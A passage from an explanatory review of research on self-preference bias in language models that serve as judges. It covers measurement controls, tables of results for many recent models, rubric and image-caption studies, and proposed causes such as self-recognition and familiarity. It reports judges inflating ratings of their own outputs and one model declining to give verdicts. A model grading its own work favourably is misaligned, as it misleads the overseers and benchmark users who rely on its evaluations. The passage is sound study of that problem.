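Roytburg and colleagues show how the two kinds of vote combine into a single bias figure. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own text is better according to the gold judgement. Let LSP be the judge's average vote for its own text in those pairs, and ILSP its average vote for its own text in the pairs where it is worse. A vote here is a preference score between 0 and 1. The judge's average vote for itself over all pairs is then

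SP = Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP.

An ideal judge would give its own text 1 whenever it is better and 0 whenever it is worse, so its average vote would be Acc. The bias is the difference, SP − Acc, and rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

The first term is the share of the vote that the judge wrongly gives to its own text, and the second is the share that it wrongly withholds. Suppose that a judge's text is better in 60% of pairs, and that its average vote for itself is 0.8 in these pairs and 0.4 in the rest. The first term is then 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, the second is 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12, and the bias is the difference, 0.04. The bias can be close to zero even when many votes are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

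The DBG score measures essentially this net figure. Poor judging alone can make it nonzero. For a judge that chooses at random, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, and the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. The measured bias is then positive for a weak writer and negative for a strong one, even though neither prefers its own text. Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP because a model cannot give itself unearned credit without it.

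But even ILSP is 0.5 for a judge that chooses at random, and a judge is likely to find it hard to judge the questions it answered badly. We would like to know how it would have voted on the same question if someone else had written the bad answer.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another bad one

The control does exactly this. For each pair in which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, the researchers look for answers by other models that also lost to that opponent's answer on the same question. They put such a substitute in the place of the judge's answer and have the judge vote again. If there are several substitutes, they average the votes. Self-preference is then the difference

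Δ = vote for one's own worse answer − vote for the substitute,

and a paired t-test shows whether the average difference is reliably above zero. The researchers applied this control to the data or set-ups of four earlier studies, including those by both groups named Chen and by Panickssery and colleagues.

Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, shows how much the control can change. Where the gold panel preferred the opponent's answer, the judge still gave its own an average vote of 39.1%. On the same instructions, it gave the substitutes 32.3%. Only the difference of 6.8 points is evidence that the judge favours its own text, which is 83% less than the original figure suggested. The remainder is still statistically significant. (The running text of the paper speaks of a fall from 49% to 3.2% for this judge, but the results for individual opponents, between 38.8% and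 41.5% before the control, agree with 39.1%.)

The control also reverses the relation between size and bias. These results are for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent. The votes for the substitutes can be found by subtraction.

| Judge size (parameters) | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for substitutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
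| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge, which had the highest DBG score at 41.7%, gave every losing answer a vote of about 50%, regardless of who wrote it. A judge choosing at random would do the same, which strongly suggests that the high score came from poor judgement. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave its own losing answers a much lower vote, but one still twice as high as the vote it gave the substitutes. So larger judges make fewer wrong votes for themselves, but a larger share of the remaining ones seems to depend on authorship.

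The rise may have another cause. A strong model's losing answer may have lost narrowly, while a weaker model's substitute lost badly. The gold judgement records only that both lost. If so, the larger judges would be right to prefer their own answers to the substitutes, and part of the 11.9 points would be a correct preference for better text.

### What the headline percentages count

The paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion describe its four summary figures inconsistently. Counting the 54 combinations of a judge and a data set in the main results gives the following.

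| Figure | Description in the paper | Closest match in the results |
|---|---|---|
| 89.6% | In the abstract, the part of self-preference that the significant results cover; in the introduction, the part that evaluator uncertainty explains | The average relative fall after the control, over 50 of the 54 combinations |
| 51% | "Examples" that remain significant | 28 of 54 combinations (52%) |
| 50% | Experiments that lose significance | 26 of 54 combinations (48%) |
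| 44% | Experiments with no bias or negative bias | 22 of 50 combinations without a significant positive result (44%); the estimate is zero or negative in 21 of 54 (39%) |

The introduction describes the 89.6% correctly, which is consistent with the conclusion's statement that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control. The abstract's wording suggests nearly the opposite, that the surviving results account for most of the self-preference. The 51% is the share of judge and data set combinations in which the average difference is significant, not a share of individual examples.

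The figure of 89.6% leaves out the four combinations in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged news summaries. Including them raises the average fall to 93.5%. Both figures are averages of percentages that can exceed 100 because the difference after the control is sometimes negative, as for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where the fall is 167%. Averaging the votes themselves is simpler. Over the same 50 combinations, the average vote for a model's own worse answer is 38.8%, and the average difference after the control is 4.8 points, a fall of 88%. The overall conclusion holds, but the differences for individual combinations range from −12.6 to 23.3 points.

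The number of significant results is also a poor measure of how common the bias is. Qwen2.5-7B had a difference of 9.4 points on mathematics, but with 29 cases and a p-value of 0.051, it counts among the models that lost significance. On AlpacaEval, significance may instead be overstated. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues drew 500 instructions from that data set, and the smallest Qwen judge faced only one opponent, yet the results list 1,476 cases for it. The same answer seems to be counted several times, perhaps once for each substitute. If the t-test treats these cases as independent, its p-values are too small.

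The control also casts some doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that judges vote for their own wrong answers less often when they reason before the verdict. For Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, the illegitimate rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence for this limited once they apply their control, and on mathematics the difference for Qwen2.5-14B did rise from −2.8 to 18.4 points with reasoning. But the difference is lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations they tested both ways, including all five on MMLU, so their tables favour reasoning more than their summary does. This comparison is rough because the numbers of cases differ a lot between the two sets of runs.

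### Can the control remove real bias?

The most obvious danger is that the substitute answer comes from a model related to the judge. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to its own answers and 6 points to those of its relatives. If the substitute is a relative's answer, the difference is only 4 points, and the control removes more than half of a real bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges do favor answers from models in their own families.

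Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without substitutes from the judge's own family, and the average difference rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Related substitutes hide some self-preference, but far too little to explain the fall of almost 90%. This is fairly good evidence for the judges they tested, most of which were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but weaker evidence for Claude judges, which the study did not include. Excluding a family also doesn't remove every relation, since a model from another developer may have learned from text that the judge wrote.

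The substitute's content also matters. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge may accept it because it matches the judge's own conclusion, and subtracting that vote removes any preference for one's own conclusions from the measurement. This is correct under the definition that Roytburg and colleagues use, which counts only the extra vote for one's own bad answer over a similarly bad one by another model. If the substitute gives a different wrong answer, the judge may prefer its own answer because it still judges it correct, and the control wrongly counts this as self-preference.

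When the researchers allowed only substitutes with the same final answer, the difference kept its sign for most judges but changed considerably in size for some. Averaged over mathematics, code and factual questions, it rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B and fell from 12.8 to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. So disagreement about the answer does not fully explain the larger differences for strong judges, although their size depends on the choice of substitutes.

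Open-ended tasks are harder, because two texts that lost to the same opponent need not be equally bad. The clearest example is the summarization of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where GPT-4's vote for its own losing summaries was 49.2%, 17.8 points below its vote for the substitutes. If the substitutes were equally good, this would mean GPT-4 was biased against itself. But they came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all more recent than GPT-4, and may have been better. In that case the control would have subtracted a deserved preference for the substitutes and could have hidden a real preference for GPT-4's own text. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a model's win rate and the average win rate of its substitutes correlate at 0.85 in their data, which makes a large mismatch unlikely in general but does not rule it out for particular judges.

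The entropy of a judge's votes measures how undecided the judge is. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers also tended to be undecided about the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits the view that hard questions cause many of the wrong votes. But it is weak evidence against self-preference, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favors. It is the same whether the judge's vote for its own text is 30% or 70%.

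The control looks only at pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse. It would miss a judge that favours itself mainly when two texts are about equally good, which is why some researchers build pairs of equal quality. The control also addresses only the cause of the wrong votes. Llama-3.1-8B still gives itself 39.1% of the vote on AlpacaEval pairs in which its answer is worse, and in a ranking where it judges its own answers, those votes raise its score whether they come from self-preference or from poor judgement.

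## How strong is the bias in recent models?

In measurements from 2026, some models clearly favour their own text, others favour their rivals' text, and the average across models is often close to zero. The same model can favour itself in one test and its rivals in another.

The widest comparison is *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, which Jinming Yang and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in June. They tested 20 judges on pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores, so that a judge's preference for its own answer would be harder to justify by quality.

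### Pairs of equal quality

Each of the 20 models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two models outside the comparison, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then scored every answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. An answer's quality score is the average of these scores. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their quality scores differ by at most 0.25.

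A judge that chooses at random would look neutral on such pairs, so the researchers also checked whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer. They gave each judge 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and measured its discriminability, the share of these pairs in which it picked the higher-scored answer. Thirteen of the 20 models reached the pass mark of 0.8.

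The bias measure combines two rates, both of which count a choice only if the judge makes it in both orders:

PIR = share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer over another model's

Null-PIR = share of equal pairs by two other models in which the judge picks the answer that the researchers designated in advance

Excess self-choice = PIR − Null-PIR

The paper abbreviates the difference as SPB, but Schaffelder and Gatt use that abbreviation for another measure, so "excess self-choice" is a clearer name. These are the values for the 13 judges that passed the discriminability test. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

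| Judge | Discriminability | PIR | Null-PIR | Excess self-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 0.87 | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 0.81 | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 0.85 | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.124 |
| Grok-3-Mini (xAI) | 0.85 | 0.499 | 0.399 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 0.86 | 0.504 | 0.415 | 0.090 |
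| Grok-4-Fast (xAI) | 0.85 | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.82 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B (Moonshot AI) | 0.85 | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B (Moonshot AI) | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.84 | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Hunyuan-A13B (Tencent) | 0.83 | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.84 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

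LongCat picked its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs rated equal, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The results changed little when the researchers varied the score difference allowed in an equal pair from 0 to 0.75 points. LongCat stayed 27 to 34 percentage points above its baseline, and Claude stayed 20 to 23 percentage points below.

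The pass mark is less trustworthy, because with 100 pairs a discriminability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04. The test therefore cannot reliably separate Gemma-3-27B, which scored 0.81, from Gemma-3-12B, which failed with 0.78 and had an excess of 0.181. It is also odd that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.55 and 0.51, no better than chance, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.77. Both are reasoning models, and they were told to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so the answer format may have caused them to fail.

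### What excess self-choice measures

Subtracting the baseline does not remove the judge's general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If the designated answer is chosen arbitrarily from the two, the judge's preferences favour it as often as they count against it. The baseline then equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, whatever its preferences are.

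A judge can have a PIR above the baseline even if authorship has no effect on its choices. For example, suppose a judge prefers numbered lists, always writes them itself and makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. If half of the other models' answers contain lists, the judge always picks its own answer over one without a list and picks it half the time over one with a list. Its PIR is then 0.75, which is 0.25 above the baseline of 0.5.

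The values for all 20 models average only 0.02, which is roughly what we would expect if the judges had similar tastes and no special preference for their own text. Models that write in the popular style would get positive values, models that write differently would get negative ones, and the two would cancel out. Ruling this out would require checking how often other judges pick LongCat's answers in the same pairs, which the measure does not do.

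The quality scores are also coarse. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the maximum difference allowed between answers counted as "equal". Depending on the judge, between 53% and 73% of all possible pairs counted as equal. When answers from a generally strong model and a weak one get the same score, the scorers are more likely to have underrated the strong model's answer than the weak one's, so a judge may be right to prefer the strong model's answer. Three human experts also reviewed 1,000 answers, chosen because their scores were close, and grouped those they considered equally good. Their groups agreed with the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, which is good for such difficult cases, but they disagreed with it on about one pair in five.

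The results by task type are too inconsistent to use. For text generation, Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an excess of 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another, while its overall value is 0.124.

### Are more capable judges less biased?

Yang and colleagues conclude that capability is often uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with low bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324, LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all write highly rated answers, but excess self-choice is near zero for DeepSeek-V3-0324, strongly positive for LongCat and strongly negative for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

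The published values give a correlation of 0.17 between discriminability and excess self-choice, or 0.34 if the direction of the bias is ignored. With 20 models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, so the data support "no clear relation" better than the claim that capable judges are more biased. The counting rule may also account for part of the 0.34, because it gives values near zero to several weak judges that reverse most of their choices.

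Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that larger models were less biased, but poor judgement probably inflated the DBG scores of their small models. Excess self-choice does not have this problem. The DBG scores also fell most steeply below 7 billion parameters, and only one of the 20 newer judges is that small. Chen and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model, whereas the 20 judges come from 11 developers and differ in much more than size. Among the Llama and Gemma judges, excess self-choice falls with size. It is −0.001 for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, −0.060 for the one with 8 billion and −0.151 for the one with 70 billion. For Gemma, it is 0.181 with 12 billion parameters and 0.152 with 27 billion. The larger Gemma model is therefore closer to neutral than the smaller one, but the larger Llama models are further from neutral than the smallest.

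The two findings are therefore compatible. Larger models are better at recognising which answer is better, so they avoid many wrong votes for their own answers, but they may still favour their own when neither answer is clearly better.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by prompting the judge to decide which answer is better on each of the five dimensions before giving a verdict. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than a comparison on one dimension, such as accuracy. In the four judges they tested, all with a high excess (LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models), the excess fell by 31.5% on average, and the researchers report that discriminability stayed high. Asking for an explanation before the verdict worked less well and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

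Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose excess fell by 69.9%, to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three models must therefore have been only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The paper describes the verdict as a majority vote over the five comparisons, but in the printed prompt the judge is told to make a final decision on overall quality and output only one letter, so nobody can check whether it made the five separate choices.

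### Grading against a rubric

Many newer benchmarks replace the overall verdict with a rubric, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges in this setting. Two of their three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. One is IFEval, which contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other is LiveCodeBench, from which they took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The judge had to say whether a program passes each test.

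They counted how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards both, and a ratio of 2 means it overlooks failures in its own answers twice as often. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and no checkable solution, so they used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard.

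| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the differences were too small or uncertain to be significant. GPT-5's interval, for example, runs from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, its ratio of 20 is far outside the range expected by chance. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely overlooked a failure in other models' programs, and dividing by that very small rate gives a large ratio.

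GPT-5 also writes better programs than most, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot. To control for this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was 0 in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither reliably different from 1. This grouping cannot control for errors that only one model makes. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem, it may write a faulty program and then, for the same reason, accept it as the judge.

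On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the five-judge panel did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. The same gap was 10.9 points for Gemma 3 4B and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of four points can change the order of leading models. But the other 11 judges scored GPT-5's answers an average of 4.5 points lower than the panel did. The lowest scores came from small models, so weaker judges may miss some of the merits of GPT-5's answers. The two Claude judges scored those answers 1.0 and 1.9 points above the panel. GPT-5's score for itself is about three points higher than theirs, and that difference is probably a fairer estimate of its self-preference.

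Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues compared grading methods on IFEval, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, and found much more self-preference in pairwise judgements than in rubric grading, even though the judges received the same criteria. A single overall score did about as well as a rubric. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias further but did not remove it. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, and stronger for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

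### Judges that see images

Some judge models can assess a text together with the image it describes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models. Each model wrote one caption for each of 4,500 images. All 12 then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without. This produced about 1.3 million scores.

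The researchers put the average scores in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They rescaled the columns so that all judges had the same average and spread, then did the same with the rows. This removes differences in leniency between judges and most differences in quality between writers. A judge's final score for its own captions shows how many standard deviations above the average judge it rated them.

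All 12 models had positive self-preference scores for their own captions, both with and without references. Without self-preference, about half of the scores should have been negative. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which misidentified wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most other judges gave that caption less than their usual score.

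These scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not the size of its bias in points. If the other 11 judges nearly agree, a judge that favors itself only slightly still gets a high score. The maximum with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL's score means it was almost the only judge to deviate. A single outlier can also hide a bias. Excluding LLaVA-1.5, an older judge that rated Qwen's captions very low, raises Qwen's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

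The consistent direction of the bias contrasts with the mixed results of Yang and colleagues. Different tasks and models may explain some of the difference, but the method probably matters too. It compares each judge with other judges of the same text, so a style that all judges rate highly is not counted as self-preference.

Koyama and colleagues also found that models built on the same base tended to favour each other's captions. A weighted combination of five judges showed very little preference for any one model's captions and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone.

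### The newest models and developers' own tests

Independent researchers have measured self-preference bias in leading models released up to spring 2026. Newer models have appeared since, and results for one version may not apply to the next, because models within the same family have shown different levels of bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including three of the most recent, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had the models select text instead of writing it, so that writing style would not affect the results. Each model chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story elements and repeated this 30 times. All ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

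GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Much of this variation reflected quality, since other judges also rated some of these models' selections highly. After controls for quality and for each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same ratings. Individual judges could still be biased, since their biases varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points when the analysis allowed them to differ.

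Telling the judge who made a selection had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues labelled selections as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised ratings by 0.43 points on average compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its ratings of selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings of those labelled as another model's.

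The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the 2026 model, includes a similar test of self-preference. According to *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the card, the test measures whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, larger for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in between for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A small difference means that the label has little effect, but the test does not measure how a model judges its own text when it isn't told who wrote it, which is the usual situation in a benchmark.

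An independent test of coding tools, reported in the newsletter article *The Quiet Bundling*, also found little bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code from their own developer more favourably.

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, along with results on self-preferential bias for 16 leading models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these included models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing says that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge. If that account is right, the lower figure is not evidence that its remaining verdicts were fairer, and longer reasoning would do little for a benchmark that needs a verdict on every pair.

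## Why would a model prefer its own text?

In most of these tests the judge isn't told who wrote each text, so its preference for its own must come from something in the texts. The judge might recognise its own writing, or it might favour text that it finds easy to predict, text in the style it would use, or answers that agree with its own. Roytburg and colleagues showed that poor judgement accounts for many wrong votes, and these explanations concern the preference that remains.

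A model's own text usually has all of these properties at once, so measuring the preference more precisely will not show which one causes it. Researchers have to change one property and check whether the preference changes too. More than one explanation may be true of the same judge.

### Self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the cause was self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail, which has summaries of a few short lines. To measure recognition, they showed the judge the same kind of pairs as in the preference test but asked which summary it had written. The recognition score works like a preference score, with 0.5 as chance.

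GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy when the alternatives came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 on average, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. Having two texts to compare seems to matter. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it almost never labelled the summary as its own, even when it was, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labelled most summaries from every source as their own. The ability also varies with the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 was less than 50% accurate and GPT-3.5 did better.

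The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. They took the training pairs from half of the articles in a collection, with the correct answer ("1" or "2") as the target, and tested the models on the other half. The paper reports over 90% accuracy for both models after 500 examples. Self-preference rose with recognition, and the relationship was roughly linear across the fine-tuned models.

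As controls, the researchers fine-tuned the same models to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail articles.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples from CNN/DailyMail | 0.59 | 0.49 |
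| Recognition, 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognition, 500 examples from XSUM | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Readability, CNN/DailyMail | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1", CNN/DailyMail | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Llama 2 fits the account less well. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, its average recognition scores were between 0.45 and 0.79. Its best accuracy was 89%, even excluding pairs where its answer changed when the order was swapped, so the claim of over 90% seems to hold only for GPT-3.5.

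Panickssery and colleagues argue from the controls that the relation is not a side effect of fine-tuning, because the control models lie on the same line. But the controls also suggest a simpler explanation for the line. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer summary, it gave its own a score of 0.17 when asked which one it had written and 0.19 when asked which one it preferred, probably because its own summaries were usually shorter. Neither question mentions length, so the model seems to have learned one rule for choosing between two summaries and applied it to every question. This is easy to do because the prompts all present an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2" in nearly the same words. If recognition training works this way, the trained model also answers the preference question by picking its own text, and the two scores have to match. Their match would not help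 much to explain why an untuned judge prefers its own text.

The results for untuned models avoid this problem, but they are only correlations. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the XSUM summaries that it identified as its own, with a rank correlation of 0.41. A third property, such as a familiar style, might influence its answers about both preference and authorship, or the judge might attribute the better summary to itself. To test the second possibility, the researchers checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, and found a slight preference against the new ones (0.46). So better writing did not cause the rise in recognition, but an untuned judge could still judge authorship by quality.

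In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully validate the causal claim. They also say it is hard to define what counts as a rival explanation. For example, if a model recognises its own text by its length, then length is part of the recognition rather than an alternative explanation.

Later work has confirmed the correlation but suggests that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason. The judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. In about 6,700 cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising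 that answer correlated with voting for it at 0.63.

Results for some additional judges show that self-recognition and self-preference can be only weakly related. Mistral-Small-24B recognised its own answers 8% of the time but voted for its own wrong answer in 73% of cases. GPT-OSS-20B recognised its own answers 76% of the time and voted for its own wrong ones about as often as Mistral did, in 72% of cases.

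A detectable signature is not enough to produce a preference either. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, five times chance. Yet the judges showed almost no average preference for their own selections after the controls. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier could compare hundreds of selections, while a judge that sees only one may not detect the pattern.

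### Familiarity

A judge may also favour its own text just because that text is easy for it to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people compared answers by two models.

The study first measured the bias of eight judges by comparing how often each agreed with people when they preferred its own answer and when they preferred the other one. For GPT-4, the rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, and the difference, 0.52, was the highest of the eight. Noise in the human verdicts may explain part of this difference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs that had a winner, so some of the verdicts against it were probably chance results that even a fair judge would not have matched.

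For six judges with open weights, the researchers then calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. In each group, they compared the judge's choices with people's. Four of the six judges (Koala, an OpenAssistant model and two sizes of Vicuna) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also did so in an additional test.

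Self-recognition would not explain why a judge favours a predictable answer by a different model, so Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the relation between perplexity and choice was similar in both groups. At a given difference in perplexity, whether the judge had written one of the answers seemed to have little additional effect on its choice.

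If familiarity rather than self-recognition causes the bias, a judge should rate another model's text as highly as its own when both are equally predictable, and it should stop favoring its own text when that text is unusual. Familiarity could also explain pro-synthetic bias and a preference for related models, whose text tends to resemble the judge's own.

Wataoka and colleagues sorted existing answers by perplexity rather than varying it experimentally. Predictable answers may also be more fluent or more conventional in format, and the judges may have responded to those qualities. The OpenAssistant model is also a problem for the theory that models prefer their own text simply because it is more predictable to them. It favoured predictable text, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, but its bias score was slightly below zero.

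The researchers also could not test GPT-4, the most biased judge, because they had no access to its perplexities. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user, while people preferred GPT-3.5's plain list. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may favour answers that follow their own policies. This preference could come from style or from the model's standard for a proper answer, and perplexity alone cannot show which.

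### Changing the wording

If the judge responds to style, giving both texts the same style should reduce the preference. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. In the attractive style, the DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. In the humorous style, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

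The rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, which would lower the scores even if the judges' behaviour did not change. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge chose at random, for example, its DBG score would be 18.7 points when the panel preferred its answers in 31.3% of pairs, and 7.2 points if the rewriting raised that share to 42.8%. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to check that the rewritten answers kept their meaning, but this comparison does not measure quality.

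Mahbub and Feng made a much smaller change by having an outside model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and were less likely to vote for their own wrong ones. For the four additional judges, the share of correct verdicts in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

The synonyms probably did not lower the quality of the answers. Annotators compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. The same alterations also had less effect when a judge compared answers by two other models, so the wording had the most effect when the judge had written it.

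This is good evidence that small details of wording contribute to the bias, but it does not show that they do so by helping a model recognize its own text. Replacing a word also makes a text less predictable, usually more so for the model that wrote it. Mahbub and Feng took their idea from methods that use this effect to detect machine-written text. Among the additional judges, Mistral-Small-24B improved most, by 6.7 points, although its recognition accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Familiarity explains that result at least as well as recognition does.

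With the synonyms, the judges also voted less often for their own answers when those answers were correct. Over all pairs with one correct answer, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. A change that merely makes the judge's own text less attractive can therefore reduce the bias without making the judge more accurate.

### Agreement with the answer

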